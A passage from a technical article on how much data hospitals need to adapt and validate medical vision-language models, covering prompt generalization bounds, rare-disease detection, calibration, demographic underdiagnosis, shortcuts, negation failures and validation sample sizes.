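CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, so for 14 prompts of ten tokens each, the gap is at most 8.7 points with 100,000 examples and 6.2 points with 200,000, at 95% confidence. A tolerance of 5 points requires about 303,000 examples. Thompson's formula, with ten dimensions and $c = 1$, requires 427,000 and more assumptions. Thompson's theorem is still useful for prompt embeddings that a computer has adjusted until they no longer correspond to any words.

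With only 200 examples, the simple formula gives a limit of 195 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

The team's refined bounds are PAC-Bayes bounds that use a language model. Before looking at the data, the researcher gives every possible prompt a probability. The formula then replaces $kN\ln V$ with the negative logarithm of the chosen prompts' probability and adds a few small terms. For handwritten ImageNet prompts, the PAC-Bayes bound on the error was 31.9%, compared with 44.8% from simple counting and a measured test error of 25.6%.

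Prompt search has the clearest advantage in its error bound when there are few examples. With 20 images in each of ten categories, prompts found by search had a test error of 13.8% and a bound of 63.4%. A linear probe on the same images had a test error of 3.8%, but its bound was 259%. The linear probe was more accurate even though a bound above 100% guarantees nothing, so a hospital shouldn't choose a method only because it has the tighter bound.

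Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, calculated error bounds using 150 to 300 examples. They first told the language model what the task was, which made relevant prompts more probable. Their best bound was 46.8% at 90% confidence, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2%. A longer prompt that they had optimised only for accuracy had a bound of 163%, which shows the value of short, predictable wording. The task was to classify online comments, so the results don't show how well prompts work on medical images.

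The language model gave that short question a probability of about 1 in 37 million. If each of 14 disease prompts had the same probability, the PAC-Bayes formula of Akinwande and colleagues would limit the gap to 3.6 percentage points with 100,000 examples. A hospital-sized dataset can give a fairly useful guarantee for prompts in plain language.

### Guarantees for trained networks

PAC-Bayes bounds can also cover a network's weights. *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (Sicilia, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applied them to photographs of skin lesions, using about 9,000 images for classifying lesions and 2,300 for outlining them. The classification network had over ten million weights, far more than the number of images.

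They first trained a network on half of the images. Its weights, with small random variations, served the same purpose as the language model's probabilities do for prompts. They then continued training on all the images. They calculated the bound by measuring the error on the second half and adding a penalty for how much the distribution of weights had changed since the first stage.

The PAC-Bayes guarantees were slightly weaker than those from a simpler method that set aside a tenth of the images for checking, but the PAC-Bayes method let the final network learn from every image. These results are direct evidence that a few thousand medical images can support a non-vacuous guarantee for a large trained network.

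The guarantee is weaker evidence that a few thousand images are enough to learn from scratch, because much of the learning could take place on the first half of the images, before the penalty started to count. Akinwande and colleagues cite an argument that bounds of this kind work much like a check on held-out data and so don't explain why the network generalizes.

Uniform convergence may not be able to explain why deep networks generalize. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits and calculated several published generalization bounds. With ten times as many training examples, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the bounds rose by a factor of about 4.8 because they depend on the size of the weights, which also grew.

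Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that better bounds of the same type can't always solve the problem. They constructed examples in which training produces classifiers with a test error of at most some small ε. Even for these classifiers alone, uniform convergence can't guarantee a gap between training and test error smaller than 1 − ε. Each classifier's decision boundary is simple overall but has tiny irregularities that depend on the training examples, and some samples fall on those irregularities. Such samples are rare for any one classifier, but uniform convergence requires a sample to be representative for all the classifiers at once.

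Nagarajan and Kolter's result is consistent with Thompson's theorem, because with a fixed encoder and a small space of prompts, the family is simple enough for uniform convergence to work. Kolter also co-authored the paper with the prompt bounds, which reaches the same conclusion about prompts. Nagarajan and Kolter's result concerns certain large models trained by gradient descent, and they note that explicit limits on the weights might change it. It is still a good reason not to assume that a guarantee for prompts will extend to the encoder.

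### Theory of contrastive pretraining

Other researchers have studied encoder training directly. Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, ask how much useful information an encoder discards. In statistics, a summary of the data is sufficient if it keeps everything the data can reveal about the quantity of interest. An encoder is approximately sufficient if it loses little information about the other member of a pair. For an image $X$, its partner $Y$ and an encoder $f$, the loss of information is

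$$\text{Suff}(f) = I(X,Y) - I(f(X),Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Oko and colleagues introduced the idea for CLIP. Lin and Mei extend it to SimCLR, a method that learns by matching two altered copies of the same image.

The information loss is provably at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and grows with the complexity of the encoder family. The second is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, because no encoder in the family is perfect. A larger network usually makes the second term smaller and the first larger.

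The theory also gives an upper limit on the error in later tasks, such as diagnosis, after pretraining. The limit is a constant times the square root of the information loss, plus an error from image alterations that change the answer, such as a crop that removes a fracture. The part of the information loss that depends on the number of pairs, $n$, shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so its square root shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$. Halving that part of the limit takes 16 times as many pairs.

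In the simplest case, where the encoder is a linear function, the limit depends on the number of weights, which is the length of the input times the length of the embedding. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, so an encoder with only ten outputs has about 500,000 weights, more than the number of pairs at most hospitals. Thompson's formula has no such term only because his encoder is already trained.

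Lin and Mei's general result does not yet give a useful sample size. One of its constants is an unspecified power of the upper bound on the exponentials in the contrastive loss. With CLIP's multiplier at its cap of 100, that bound is $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$.

The theory also describes the encoder with the lowest training loss, which real training may not find. Large batches do no harm in Lin and Mei's theorem, but they made standard training fail in Gao and colleagues' experiments with chest X-rays. The information an encoder keeps about a report may also be irrelevant to diagnosis. Lin and Mei prove only that some function of the embedding can perform the later task well, not that a prompt or a linear probe will find it.

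*Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) continues this line of work by analysing how the generalization gap affects retrieval and zero-shot classification. It also tests how many mismatched examples CLIP training needs for each dataset size. Such results may eventually lead to practical sample sizes for pretraining, but for now the theory mainly shows which quantities matter.

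### What a hospital can use the theorem for

Thompson's theorem supports using hospital data to adjust the prompts of an encoder that is already trained. The hospital should use patients whose data did not train the encoder, count each patient once, and fix a small set of directions before looking at the labels. For prompts written in words, the simpler bound from Akinwande and colleagues is better.

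The hospital can also compare several finished encoders this way. If it chooses among ten encoders and adjusts the prompts for each, the union bound adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the part of the formula in brackets. With a tolerance of 0.05 and $c = 1$, this adds about 920 examples to the 427,000 already needed.

The same argument can apply to a linear probe, which also uses a simple rule on a fixed embedding, but only if the hospital limits the size of the weights and uses only a few directions in the embedding, chosen beforehand. A probe on all 512 numbers in the embedding would need millions of examples for a comparable guarantee, though it may work well with far fewer.

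The theorem does not justify training an encoder, whether from scratch or by continual pretraining. The evidence for doing so comes from experiments such as the Mayo Clinic study and Merlin. To check whether its archive is large enough, a hospital could train models on a tenth, a third and all of it, then compare them on the same held-out patients.

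## Rare diseases, patient groups and other hospitals

A test on held-out patients usually produces one average score, which can be good even if the model fails badly for some patients. The model may miss a rare disease, give probabilities that are far off for a few people, overlook illness more often in one group than in another, or do worse at a hospital with different patients and equipment. A vision-language model can also misread a prompt or answer without using the image. More data of the same kind would reduce some of these failures but not others.

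### Rare diseases

A rare disease has few cases to learn from and also counts for little in the training loss. Suppose a classifier assigns every patient a probability equal to the disease's prevalence. Its average cross-entropy is 0.50 if the disease affects 20% of patients, but only 0.008 if it affects 0.1%. Perfect predictions would reduce either figure to 0, so learning the common disease can lower the loss about 63 times as much. Contrastive training has a similar problem, because a random batch of 128 patients includes someone with the rarer disease only about one time in eight.

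The CXR-LT competitions measure the effect on chest X-rays. Their main score is average precision, which is essentially the AUPRC used in the Mayo study. *CXR-LT 2024* (2025) describes an edition based on MIMIC-CXR, which has more images than most hospitals own. The winning team averaged 0.567 on findings present in more than 10% of the training images, 0.263 on those in 1% to 10%, and 0.136 on those in less than 1%. Random guessing would score below 0.01 on the last group, so the model had learned something about rare findings, but most of the cases it flagged would still be false alarms.

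The training set for the 2026 CXR-LT challenge contained 142,928 PadChest images with labels extracted from reports, which is close to what a single hospital might have. Teams could also use models pretrained on other data. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 30 findings on 1,400 test images whose labels radiologists had reviewed.

| Frequency of the finding | Winning team | Second team |
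|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | 0.734 | 0.736 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.484 | 0.489 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.468 | 0.455 |
| Under 0.1% | 0.826 | 0.328 |

The winner's 0.826 doesn't show that very rare findings are easy. For hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung), the winner scored a perfect 1.000 and the next two teams 0.013 and 0.003. We would expect these scores if the test contained a single case, which the winner ranked first and the second team ranked about 77th. This finding and three others account for nine tenths of the winner's overall lead of 0.585 to 0.483, so a handful of images may have decided the competition.

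More data of the same kind would help with rare diseases, but a hospital with 46 training cases of a disease would have to double its archive to get 92. In the 2024 competition, the winning team generated synthetic images of rare findings, while the second and third teams gave rare findings more weight in the loss. All three scored between 0.133 and 0.136 on the rarest group, so neither method had a clear advantage. Cases from other hospitals would add more than either method because they show the disease in new patients.

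A hospital can also find more rare cases by lowering the score at which the model flags an X-ray. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this on an ordinary image classifier in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*. They trained the classifier with extra weight on rare findings and on patient groups with few cases, then compared the usual cut-offs, which maximise F1, with lower ones for the rare findings. The lower cut-offs had to keep the positive predictive value above a chosen minimum on a separate set of patients.

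| Cut-offs for rare findings | Missed, VinDr-CXR | Alerts per 100 studies, VinDr-CXR | Missed, MIMIC-CXR | Alerts per 100 studies, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 | 47.1% | 4.9 | 86.6% | 6.4 |
| Predictive value of at least 10% | 31.3% | 18.2 | 81.1% | 7.1 |
| Predictive value of at least 5% | 26.9% | 38.9 | 74.1% | 19.3 |

Both test sets contain about 3.7 rare findings per 100 studies, so with the lowest cut-offs, at least 90% of the alerts on VinDr-CXR and 81% of those on MIMIC-CXR must be false. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the disease is and how much time radiologists have. The VinDr-CXR results are uncertain because the test set has only 56 rare findings.

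### Diseases a model never reports

A model can also miss a disease that isn't especially rare. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked text-generating models whether X-rays showed a particular finding. They tested seven findings, each with 432 X-rays that showed it and 432 that didn't.

MedGemma's 4-billion-parameter version had the highest average accuracy of the five models in the main comparison, 69.8%, but detected only 38% of the 432 pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs). Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B detected none. They also missed every pneumothorax in a second dataset, where radiologists had outlined each one, including the 144 largest. These two models' written explanations were fluent and often described the signs of a collapsed lung before stating that they were absent.

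An average can hide a model's failure on one finding. A model that is right 90% of the time on six findings and always answers "no" to the seventh averages 84% on a balanced test. If only 2% of patients have the seventh finding, "no" is right 98% of the time, and the average rises to 91%.

A linear probe on the models' internal values could detect pneumothorax, so some of the information was present but didn't reach the answer. Larger models helped but still missed many cases. Increasing Qwen2.5-VL from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised the share of pneumothoraces it found from 0% to 4%, and increasing MedGemma from 4 to 27 billion raised its share from 38% to 57%. Training on medical data had mixed effects. Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B are both medical versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Lingshu found 67% and HuatuoGPT none. A hospital therefore needs to check each disease separately, whatever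 the size of the model or its training set.

### Probabilities that are wrong for a few patients

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability, such as 0% to 10% and 10% to 20%. In each bin, one compares the average stated probability with how often the predicted event occurred. The ECE is the average difference, weighted by the number of patients in each bin. With $n_b$ of the $N$ patients in bin $b$,

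$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{observed frequency}_b - \text{average stated probability}_b\right|.$$

Suppose a model gives 9,900 patients a 2% probability of having a disease, and 198 of them (2%) have it. The model is perfectly calibrated for this group. It gives another 100 patients a 90% probability, but only 30 of them have the disease. The second group is off by 60 percentage points but makes up only 1% of patients, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006. This looks excellent, even though 70 of the 100 patients given a 90% probability don't have the disease.

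Thompson also warns that a model with a low ECE may be dangerously miscalibrated for rare conditions. A model that gives every patient a probability equal to the prevalence has an ECE of 0, even though it detects nothing.

In Pham and colleagues' results on VinDr-CXR, a hospital that chose the model with the lower ECE would have picked the one that missed more rare findings. Their standard classifier had an ECE of only 0.012 but missed 66.5% of the rare findings at its usual cut-offs. The version with extra weight on rare findings and small groups had an ECE of 0.056 and missed 47.1%.

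The ECE also depends on which patients are in the test. In Kale and Bajwa's balanced test for pneumothorax, Qwen2.5-VL-7B always answered "no", with an average confidence of 97.6%. It was right 50% of the time, so its ECE was 0.476. If only 5% of the patients had a pneumothorax, the same answers would be right 95% of the time. With the same confidence, the ECE would be about 0.03, but the model would still miss every case.

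The choice of bins also affects the ECE, so *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) reports it alongside the Brier score, which needs no bins. Neither number replaces a separate check of the patients with high predicted probabilities.

Developers can often improve calibration without more image-text pairs. *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that medical models often gave wrong answers with high confidence, and that adding a calibration term when adjusting prompts reduced this overconfidence without lowering accuracy much. In *MVC-Bench* (2026), a correction lowered the expected calibration error of a CLIP model for diabetic eye disease from 4.4% to 3.0%, while accuracy stayed at about 68%.

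Corrections for a rare disease require enough patients with high predicted probabilities. The earlier archive of 58,000 patients would have a test set of 5,800, so a group making up 1% of it would contain 58 people. If 30% of them have the disease, the 95% margin of error on that figure is about 12 percentage points. More data of the same kind would help here if the patients' diagnoses are reliable.

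### Missed diagnoses by patient group

Errors in different groups can cancel out in the expected calibration error (ECE). If a model gives everyone a 20% probability of having a disease, but 30% of women and 10% of men have it, its ECE is 0 across equal numbers of women and men and 0.10 within each sex.

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defined underdiagnosis as falsely declaring a sick patient healthy. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether CheXzero underdiagnosed some demographic groups more than others. CheXzero started from CLIP's weights and was trained further on X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR, as a hospital might do with its own archive.

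On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists for several findings, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But the share of sick patients it missed varied more between patient groups than the share the radiologists missed. On MIMIC-CXR, the model wrongly classified women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 as healthy more often than other patients. Among women, the rate was about 20 percentage points higher for those aged 18 to 40 than for those over 80.

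Yang and colleagues also tested 48 findings in PadChest. The difference between women and men was more than 5 points for 31 findings and reached 24 points for multiple lung nodules. The difference between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was more than 20 points for 45 findings. The largest difference, 100 points for breathing tubes in the neck, is less reliable because there were only 163 such images, and probably few of them came from young adults.

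A shortage of images can't be the main reason for the differences by age and sex. MIMIC-CXR has 49,353 images of people aged 18 to 40 and 53,935 of people over 80, and women account for 48% of its images.

A more likely cause is that the model uses the same cut-off for everyone but gives different groups different scores. A linear probe on CheXzero's embeddings could identify a patient's group, with an AUROC of 0.94 for ages 18 to 40, 0.92 for women and 0.78 for Black patients. Radiologists did little better than chance at identifying race. If young people are ill less often, a model may give a 30-year-old a probability of 15% and an 85-year-old with the same faint shadow 40%. A cut-off of 25% then flags only the older patient, even if both probabilities are well calibrated. The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms, which fits this explanation.

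If this is right, more X-rays from the same hospital won't remove the differences. Balancing the data isn't a reliable solution either. The table shows Pham and colleagues' results for rare findings on MIMIC-CXR, including the share missed in whichever group fared worst.

| Groups compared by | Standard training | Extra weight on rare findings and small groups | Extra weight and lower cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
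| Sex | 90.8% | 91.2% | 79.5% |
| Age | 94.9% | 98.3% | 87.3% |
| Race | 96.0% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Insurance | 90.5% | 90.2% | 81.9% |

The extra weight made almost no difference for sex, race or insurance and worsened the result for age. Lower cut-offs helped every time, though the model still missed most rare findings. On VinDr-CXR, the extra weight and lower cut-offs together reduced the worst figure by sex from 70.5% to 15.7%. But sex was recorded for only about half of the test images, so this result is based on very few cases.

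In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), classifiers pretrained on 565,000 synthetic X-rays and then trained on 66,000 real ones had moderately smaller gaps between the best and worst patient groups than classifiers trained only on the real images. The gap in how often the classifiers wrongly declared patients healthy fell from 35 to 27 points on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and from 60 to a still very large 49 on PadChest.

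*FairLLaVA* (2026) found that giving small patient groups more weight, or repeating their examples, narrowed some gaps between groups in machine-written reports but left others fairly large or noticeably lowered overall quality. Small gaps alone aren't enough, because a model can do equally badly for every group. A general Qwen model had the smallest gaps by race and age, but its reports scored less than half as well as FairLLaVA's.

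The race and sex stated in a prompt can also affect a model's accuracy. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 radiology cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Accuracy differed significantly in ten comparisons with a basic prompt, and in none when the prompt asked the models to reason step by step. In CheXzero, mentioning the patient's group in the prompt narrowed the gaps for lung opacity but not for pneumonia. Because these effects can depend on wording, a hospital should test the exact prompts it plans to use.

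### Other hospitals

A distribution shift occurs when a model is used with patients or equipment that differ from those in its training data. Blankemeier and colleagues measured the effect on Merlin, their abdominal CT model. Its average zero-shot F1 score was 0.741 on scans from its own hospital and 0.647 on scans from elsewhere. On Merlin's learning curve, cutting the number of training scans to about a thirteenth would lower the score by the same amount.

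Merlin still did well elsewhere on large or obvious findings, such as fluid around the lungs, an enlarged spleen or a missing gallbladder. It did worse on subtler ones, including appendicitis, cancer that had spread and air outside the bowel. Some of these are among the most dangerous to miss, so the average understates the problem.

The external score is hard to judge. If the external test had the same balance of cases as the internal one, flagging every scan would score 0.67, more than Merlin. Merlin could still be quite informative, because a classifier that finds half of the cases and gives false alarms for 5% of healthy patients would also score about 0.65 on such a test. Merlin may just need a different cut-off at the new hospital.

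An external test can also overestimate a model's performance. The 2026 CXR-LT competition included six findings that were not labelled in the training data. The best team's average precision on these was 0.436 on images from PadChest, the source of the training data, and 0.514 on images from the NIH. All three teams did better on the NIH images, even though these had lower resolution, were brighter on average and included far more front-to-back views, which hospitals often take of patients too ill to stand.

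Dong and colleagues suggest several reasons. They had only 79 NIH images. They selected these because radiologists had confirmed one of the six findings, so clear cases may be overrepresented. Average precision also depends on how common each finding is, and curvature of the spine appeared in 80% of the PadChest images but 35% of the NIH ones. The result therefore doesn't show that the models work better at other hospitals.

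In a more controlled test in the same study, Dong and colleagues enlarged or shrank each test image by 10%, shifted it by 10% and added noise to about half of the images. A radiologist would probably hardly notice most of these changes, but the winning team's average precision on the 30 labelled findings fell from 0.585 to 0.529.

### Shortcuts

Models perform worse at other hospitals partly because they learn shortcuts, which are cues that accompany a disease in the training data but aren't signs of it. For example, doctors use chest drains to treat pneumothorax. Suppose a drain appears in 80% of one hospital's X-rays labelled as pneumothorax and 5% of its other X-rays. A model that detects only drains would have a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% there. Its sensitivity could fall to almost zero at an emergency department that takes X-rays before treatment. Even at the first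 hospital, it would mainly find patients whose doctors already knew the diagnosis.

Real data come close to this. In ChestX-ray14, a public NIH collection, Kale and Bajwa asked two models about 150 X-rays with pneumothorax, and both reported a drain in more than half of them. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), wiring such as pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads was one of the main features a model used to call CheXpert images abnormal. Such wiring is a sign that a doctor was already worried about the patient. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which classifiers recognised traces of the scanner, features linked to race and other signals that happened to accompany disease.

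Contrastive training can strengthen shortcuts. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the model's accuracy in locating an enlarged heart fell from 39% to 21% late in training, as its attention moved to markers and devices. The training loss kept improving, so a hospital that monitored only the loss would have chosen the worse model.

More X-rays from the same hospital won't remove a shortcut, because the cue and the disease will still appear together. The model needs examples that separate them, such as untreated pneumothorax without a drain and drains in patients whose lung has fully expanded again. Some may already be in the archive, and others may have to come from other hospitals or departments. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for choosing varied data over more data. A model trained on 280,000 pairs, selected to favour unusual images and reports, did at least as well as one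 trained on all 1.2 million when tested on three collections from outside the training sources. But the pairs came from many hospitals, so the study doesn't show how well a varied selection from one hospital would work elsewhere.

### Negation

In zero-shot classification, a model often chooses between prompts such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". These differ only by the word "no", and the contrastive loss can reward a text encoder for recognising "pneumonia" even if it largely ignores that word.

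*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) tested CLIP models on questions with four possible answers, some of them negated. Most scored at or slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, and none reached 40%. Larger and newer models did no better, which suggests that models don't learn negation well from the usual image-text pairs from the web at any scale.

A model can fail to learn negation even though radiology reports contain plenty of it. Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025), in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, tested a chest X-ray model from Stanford's CheXagent project. When they asked for images without a pleural effusion, it often retrieved images with one. They then trained its text encoder on a balanced set of 230 images, contrasting each image and its prompt with an image and prompt showing the opposite.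 Accuracy rose by nearly 15% on negated and compound prompts and fell slightly on positive ones.

The test had only 70 images and covered one finding, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the model seems to have learned something from a few hundred well-chosen examples that it had not learned from a much larger set of ordinary reports. A hospital can create such examples from its existing archive.

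A hospital can also avoid the problem by rewording the prompt. *NAST* (2026) introduces a test that compares negated descriptions with positive ones of the same state, such as "no pneumonia" and "aerated lungs". If a model handles the positive description much better, the difficulty comes from the negation rather than the image. But the two phrases don't mean quite the same thing, so the hospital should check any replacement on patients with known diagnoses.

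### Answers that don't depend on the image

A model should give the same answer to "Is there a pleural effusion?" and "Can you see a pleural effusion?" But stable answers don't prove that it is reliable, because a model that ignores the image may be very stable. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, reworded each question several times and also asked it without the X-ray. On PadChest, the radiology model LLaVA-Rad changed its answer under rewording for only 1.5% of questions. For the other 98.5%, its answer also stayed the same without the image.

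The model's accuracy was 82.6%, only slightly above the 81% it would have scored by answering "yes" to every question. Its confidence in these answers was also high, so an uncertainty check would not have flagged them.

Sadanandan and Behzadan then trained models to answer consistently. For MedGemma on MIMIC-CXR, the share of questions with unstable answers fell from 43% to 4%, but the share with stable answers that stayed the same without the image rose from 26% to 79%. They see this as a general conflict between consistency and use of the image, but the evidence is mixed, because the same kind of training reduced LLaVA-Rad's share of such answers on both datasets, from 98.5% to 44.7% on PadChest. The strong correlation they report also follows partly from their definition, since an answer must be stable to count as dangerous. An answer that stays the same without the image may also still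 have used it. For example, a model that answers "no" by default will also answer "no" after correctly reading a normal X-ray.

Lotfinia and colleagues used a better test. They kept the question but replaced the X-ray with one from another patient with either the same or the opposite diagnosis. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question. Another model changed its answers about as often when the diagnosis stayed the same as when it was reversed. Three other multimodal models used the image, but when the new X-ray made their correct answers wrong, they still repeated about half of them.

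On all 2,548 questions, a language model given no X-rays scored 55.3%, higher than two of the five multimodal models. It reached 91.8% on a set in which every finding was present, because it nearly always answered "yes". On questions that required the image, the best multimodal model had a balanced accuracy of 63.4%, compared with 53.0% for the language model.

A linear probe on the fixed RAD-DINO image encoder, a simpler method, did better than every multimodal model on the questions about whether a finding was present, with a balanced accuracy of 68.5%. The probe receives only the image, so it can't answer from the wording of a question, but it could still use shortcuts in the image. In a separate comparison on 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

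More questions of the same kind would probably make this problem worse if most of them have the same answer. The training data needs to pair the same question with different images that give opposite answers, so that a model can't answer from the wording alone. A hospital could create such questions from its labelled X-rays.

### Evidence of harm in clinical use

These failures come from tests on stored images. Evidence from clinical use is much weaker and mostly concerns medical AI in general. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described harm and 4% near misses. The review says such reports can't show how often harm occurs. Missed diagnoses are especially easy to undercount, because someone has to discover the disease later and trace the error to the software.

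The reports also contain little information about medical imaging. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 943 reports to AI devices in the United States between 2010 and 2023. The vast majority concerned two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor.

Most of the recalled AI devices were for radiology, so recalls provide more evidence about imaging. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* counted 43 recalls among 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. Only 13 of the recalled devices had reported clinical performance studies, of which one gave results by sex and two by age. For most of the recalled devices, therefore, nobody outside the company could have checked whether they missed more disease in some groups than in others.

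According to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 4.8% of all devices. The difference is based on 17 recalls and could have causes other than the missing studies. Problems with the device's output were a reason for ten recalls, slightly fewer than problems with how people used the software or with its operation. None of these figures separates vision-language models from other AI, so they can't show how often the failures described here have harmed patients.

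## What testing on held-out patients can guarantee

A hospital can look for most of these failures before it uses a model by testing the finished model on patients whose data wasn't used to build it. Such a test also supports a stronger guarantee than Thompson's theorem, because the theorem has to cover every prompt the hospital might choose, while the test has to cover only the one classifier the hospital fixed before looking at the test patients.

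For a tolerance of 5 percentage points, Thompson's formula required 427,000 examples in the earlier case with ten dimensions, while Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 test patients. Hoeffding's inequality also contains no unknown constant and holds for any number of weights and any embedding dimension. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, explain that complexity doesn't matter here because a validation study doesn't involve learning how the inputs relate to the disease.

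### How many patients with the disease

For a particular disease, the hospital also needs the sensitivity, which depends only on the patients who have the disease. If the classifier finds about 90% of them, the 95% margin of error with $n$ such patients is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{n}}.$$

The margin is 5 percentage points when $n$ is about 138. Hoeffding's inequality would require 738 patients because it allows for any sensitivity, including 50%, where the estimate varies most by chance. The shorter formula is an approximation, and the hospital has to guess the sensitivity before using it. If the sensitivity turns out to be 70%, 138 patients give a margin of 7.6 points.

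Finding 138 patients with the disease may require a very large sample:

| Share of patients with the disease | Patients needed for 138 cases | Patients needed for 138 cases within a group that makes up a tenth of all patients |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,380 | 13,800 |
| 1% | 13,800 | 138,000 |
| 0.1% | 138,000 | 1.38 million |

The last column assumes that the disease is equally common in the smaller group. The earlier archive of 200,000 X-rays covers about 58,000 patients. If the hospital sets aside a tenth of them for testing, it has about 58 cases of a disease that affects 1% of patients, and the margin is 7.7 points. The smaller group has about six cases. Even if the classifier finds all six, its sensitivity in that group could be as low as 54%.

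A hospital that downloads a finished model can use its whole archive for testing, which gives it about 580 cases and a margin of 2.4 points. If the hospital trains a model instead, each patient in the training set is one fewer for the test.

The hospital can avoid getting expert labels for all 13,800 patients by searching its records for people with the disease and adding a random sample of people without it. But a search of radiology reports won't find patients whose disease the radiologist missed. The model may well miss the disease in these patients too, so leaving them out would make the measured sensitivity too high. Later scans or biopsies can identify some of them.

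### Testing the probabilities

Measuring calibration usually requires a larger test set. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) recommend calculating a sample size for each important measure and using the largest, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*. Their example is a model that predicts which adults in hospital with covid-19 will get worse, which happened to 43% of them.

| Measure | Patients needed |
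|---|---|
| AUROC | 347 |
| Net benefit of treating patients with a risk above 30% | 407 |
| Observed cases divided by predicted cases | 423 |
| Calibration slope, which is below 1 if the probabilities are too extreme | 949 |

Riley and colleagues therefore recommend at least 949 patients, of whom about 408 will get worse. Common rules of thumb are to use only 100 or 200 patients with the outcome and as many without it. When the team simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model, the observed risk at a given predicted risk typically varied by 20 to 25 percentage points from one test to another if 100 patients got worse, and by 5 to 15 points if 408 did.

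For rare outcomes, the ratio of observed to predicted cases needs the most patients. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of ovarian cancer surgery, applies the method of Riley and colleagues to a future model with an AUROC of 0.7. The required sample is 416 patients if half have the outcome, 1,538 if 20% do, and 18,839 if 2% do. The underlying formula is

$$n = \frac{1-\phi}{\phi\, s^2},$$

where $\phi$ is the share of patients with the outcome and $s$ is the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio. With the same precision, an outcome that affects 1% of patients requires about 38,000.

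That precision may be more than a hospital needs. It keeps the ratio within about 10% of its true value, and 10% of a 1% risk is only 0.1 percentage points. A hospital that accepts an error of 20% needs a quarter as many patients, about 9,500.

All these calculations depend on a guess at the performance the study is supposed to measure. Sadatsafavi and colleagues replace the single guess with a range of plausible values. A hospital can then choose a sample size that has, say, a 90% chance of reaching the desired precision, and can set separate targets for small patient groups. Sadatsafavi and colleagues also calculated that deciding whether using a covid-19 model does more good than harm required considerably fewer patients than measuring its calibration precisely.

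### Using the same test patients again

If the hospital changes the model after a disappointing test result and tests it again on the same patients, the original guarantee no longer holds, because the first result influenced the new version. The bound that Akinwande and colleagues use for prompts also covers this case if it is applied to every possible version of the model instead of every possible prompt.

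How much the guarantee weakens depends on what the hospital learns from each test. These are the guaranteed tolerances with 738 patients at 95% confidence:

| Use of the test patients | Tolerance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One version, tested once | 5.0 |
| 20 versions, all fixed in advance | 6.7 |
| 20 rounds of changes, learning only "pass" or "fail" each time | 10.9 |
| 20 rounds of changes, learning the exact error rate each time | 30.3 |

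Twenty pass-or-fail results can occur in about a million sequences, each of which could lead the developers to a different final model, and the bound has to cover all of these models. An exact error rate has 739 possible values, from 0 to 738 errors, so twenty exact error rates could lead to far more final models.

These are worst cases, and the real loss is often much smaller. But the hospital can't measure that loss using the same patients. It should compare versions on other patients and use the test set once, at the end. If it has to test again, it needs new patients.

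Public test sets have the same problem on a larger scale. Many groups have published results on CheXpert's 500 test images, and later groups can copy the methods that scored well. A high score on those images is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on patients whose images nobody has tested on before.

### Sets of possible diagnoses

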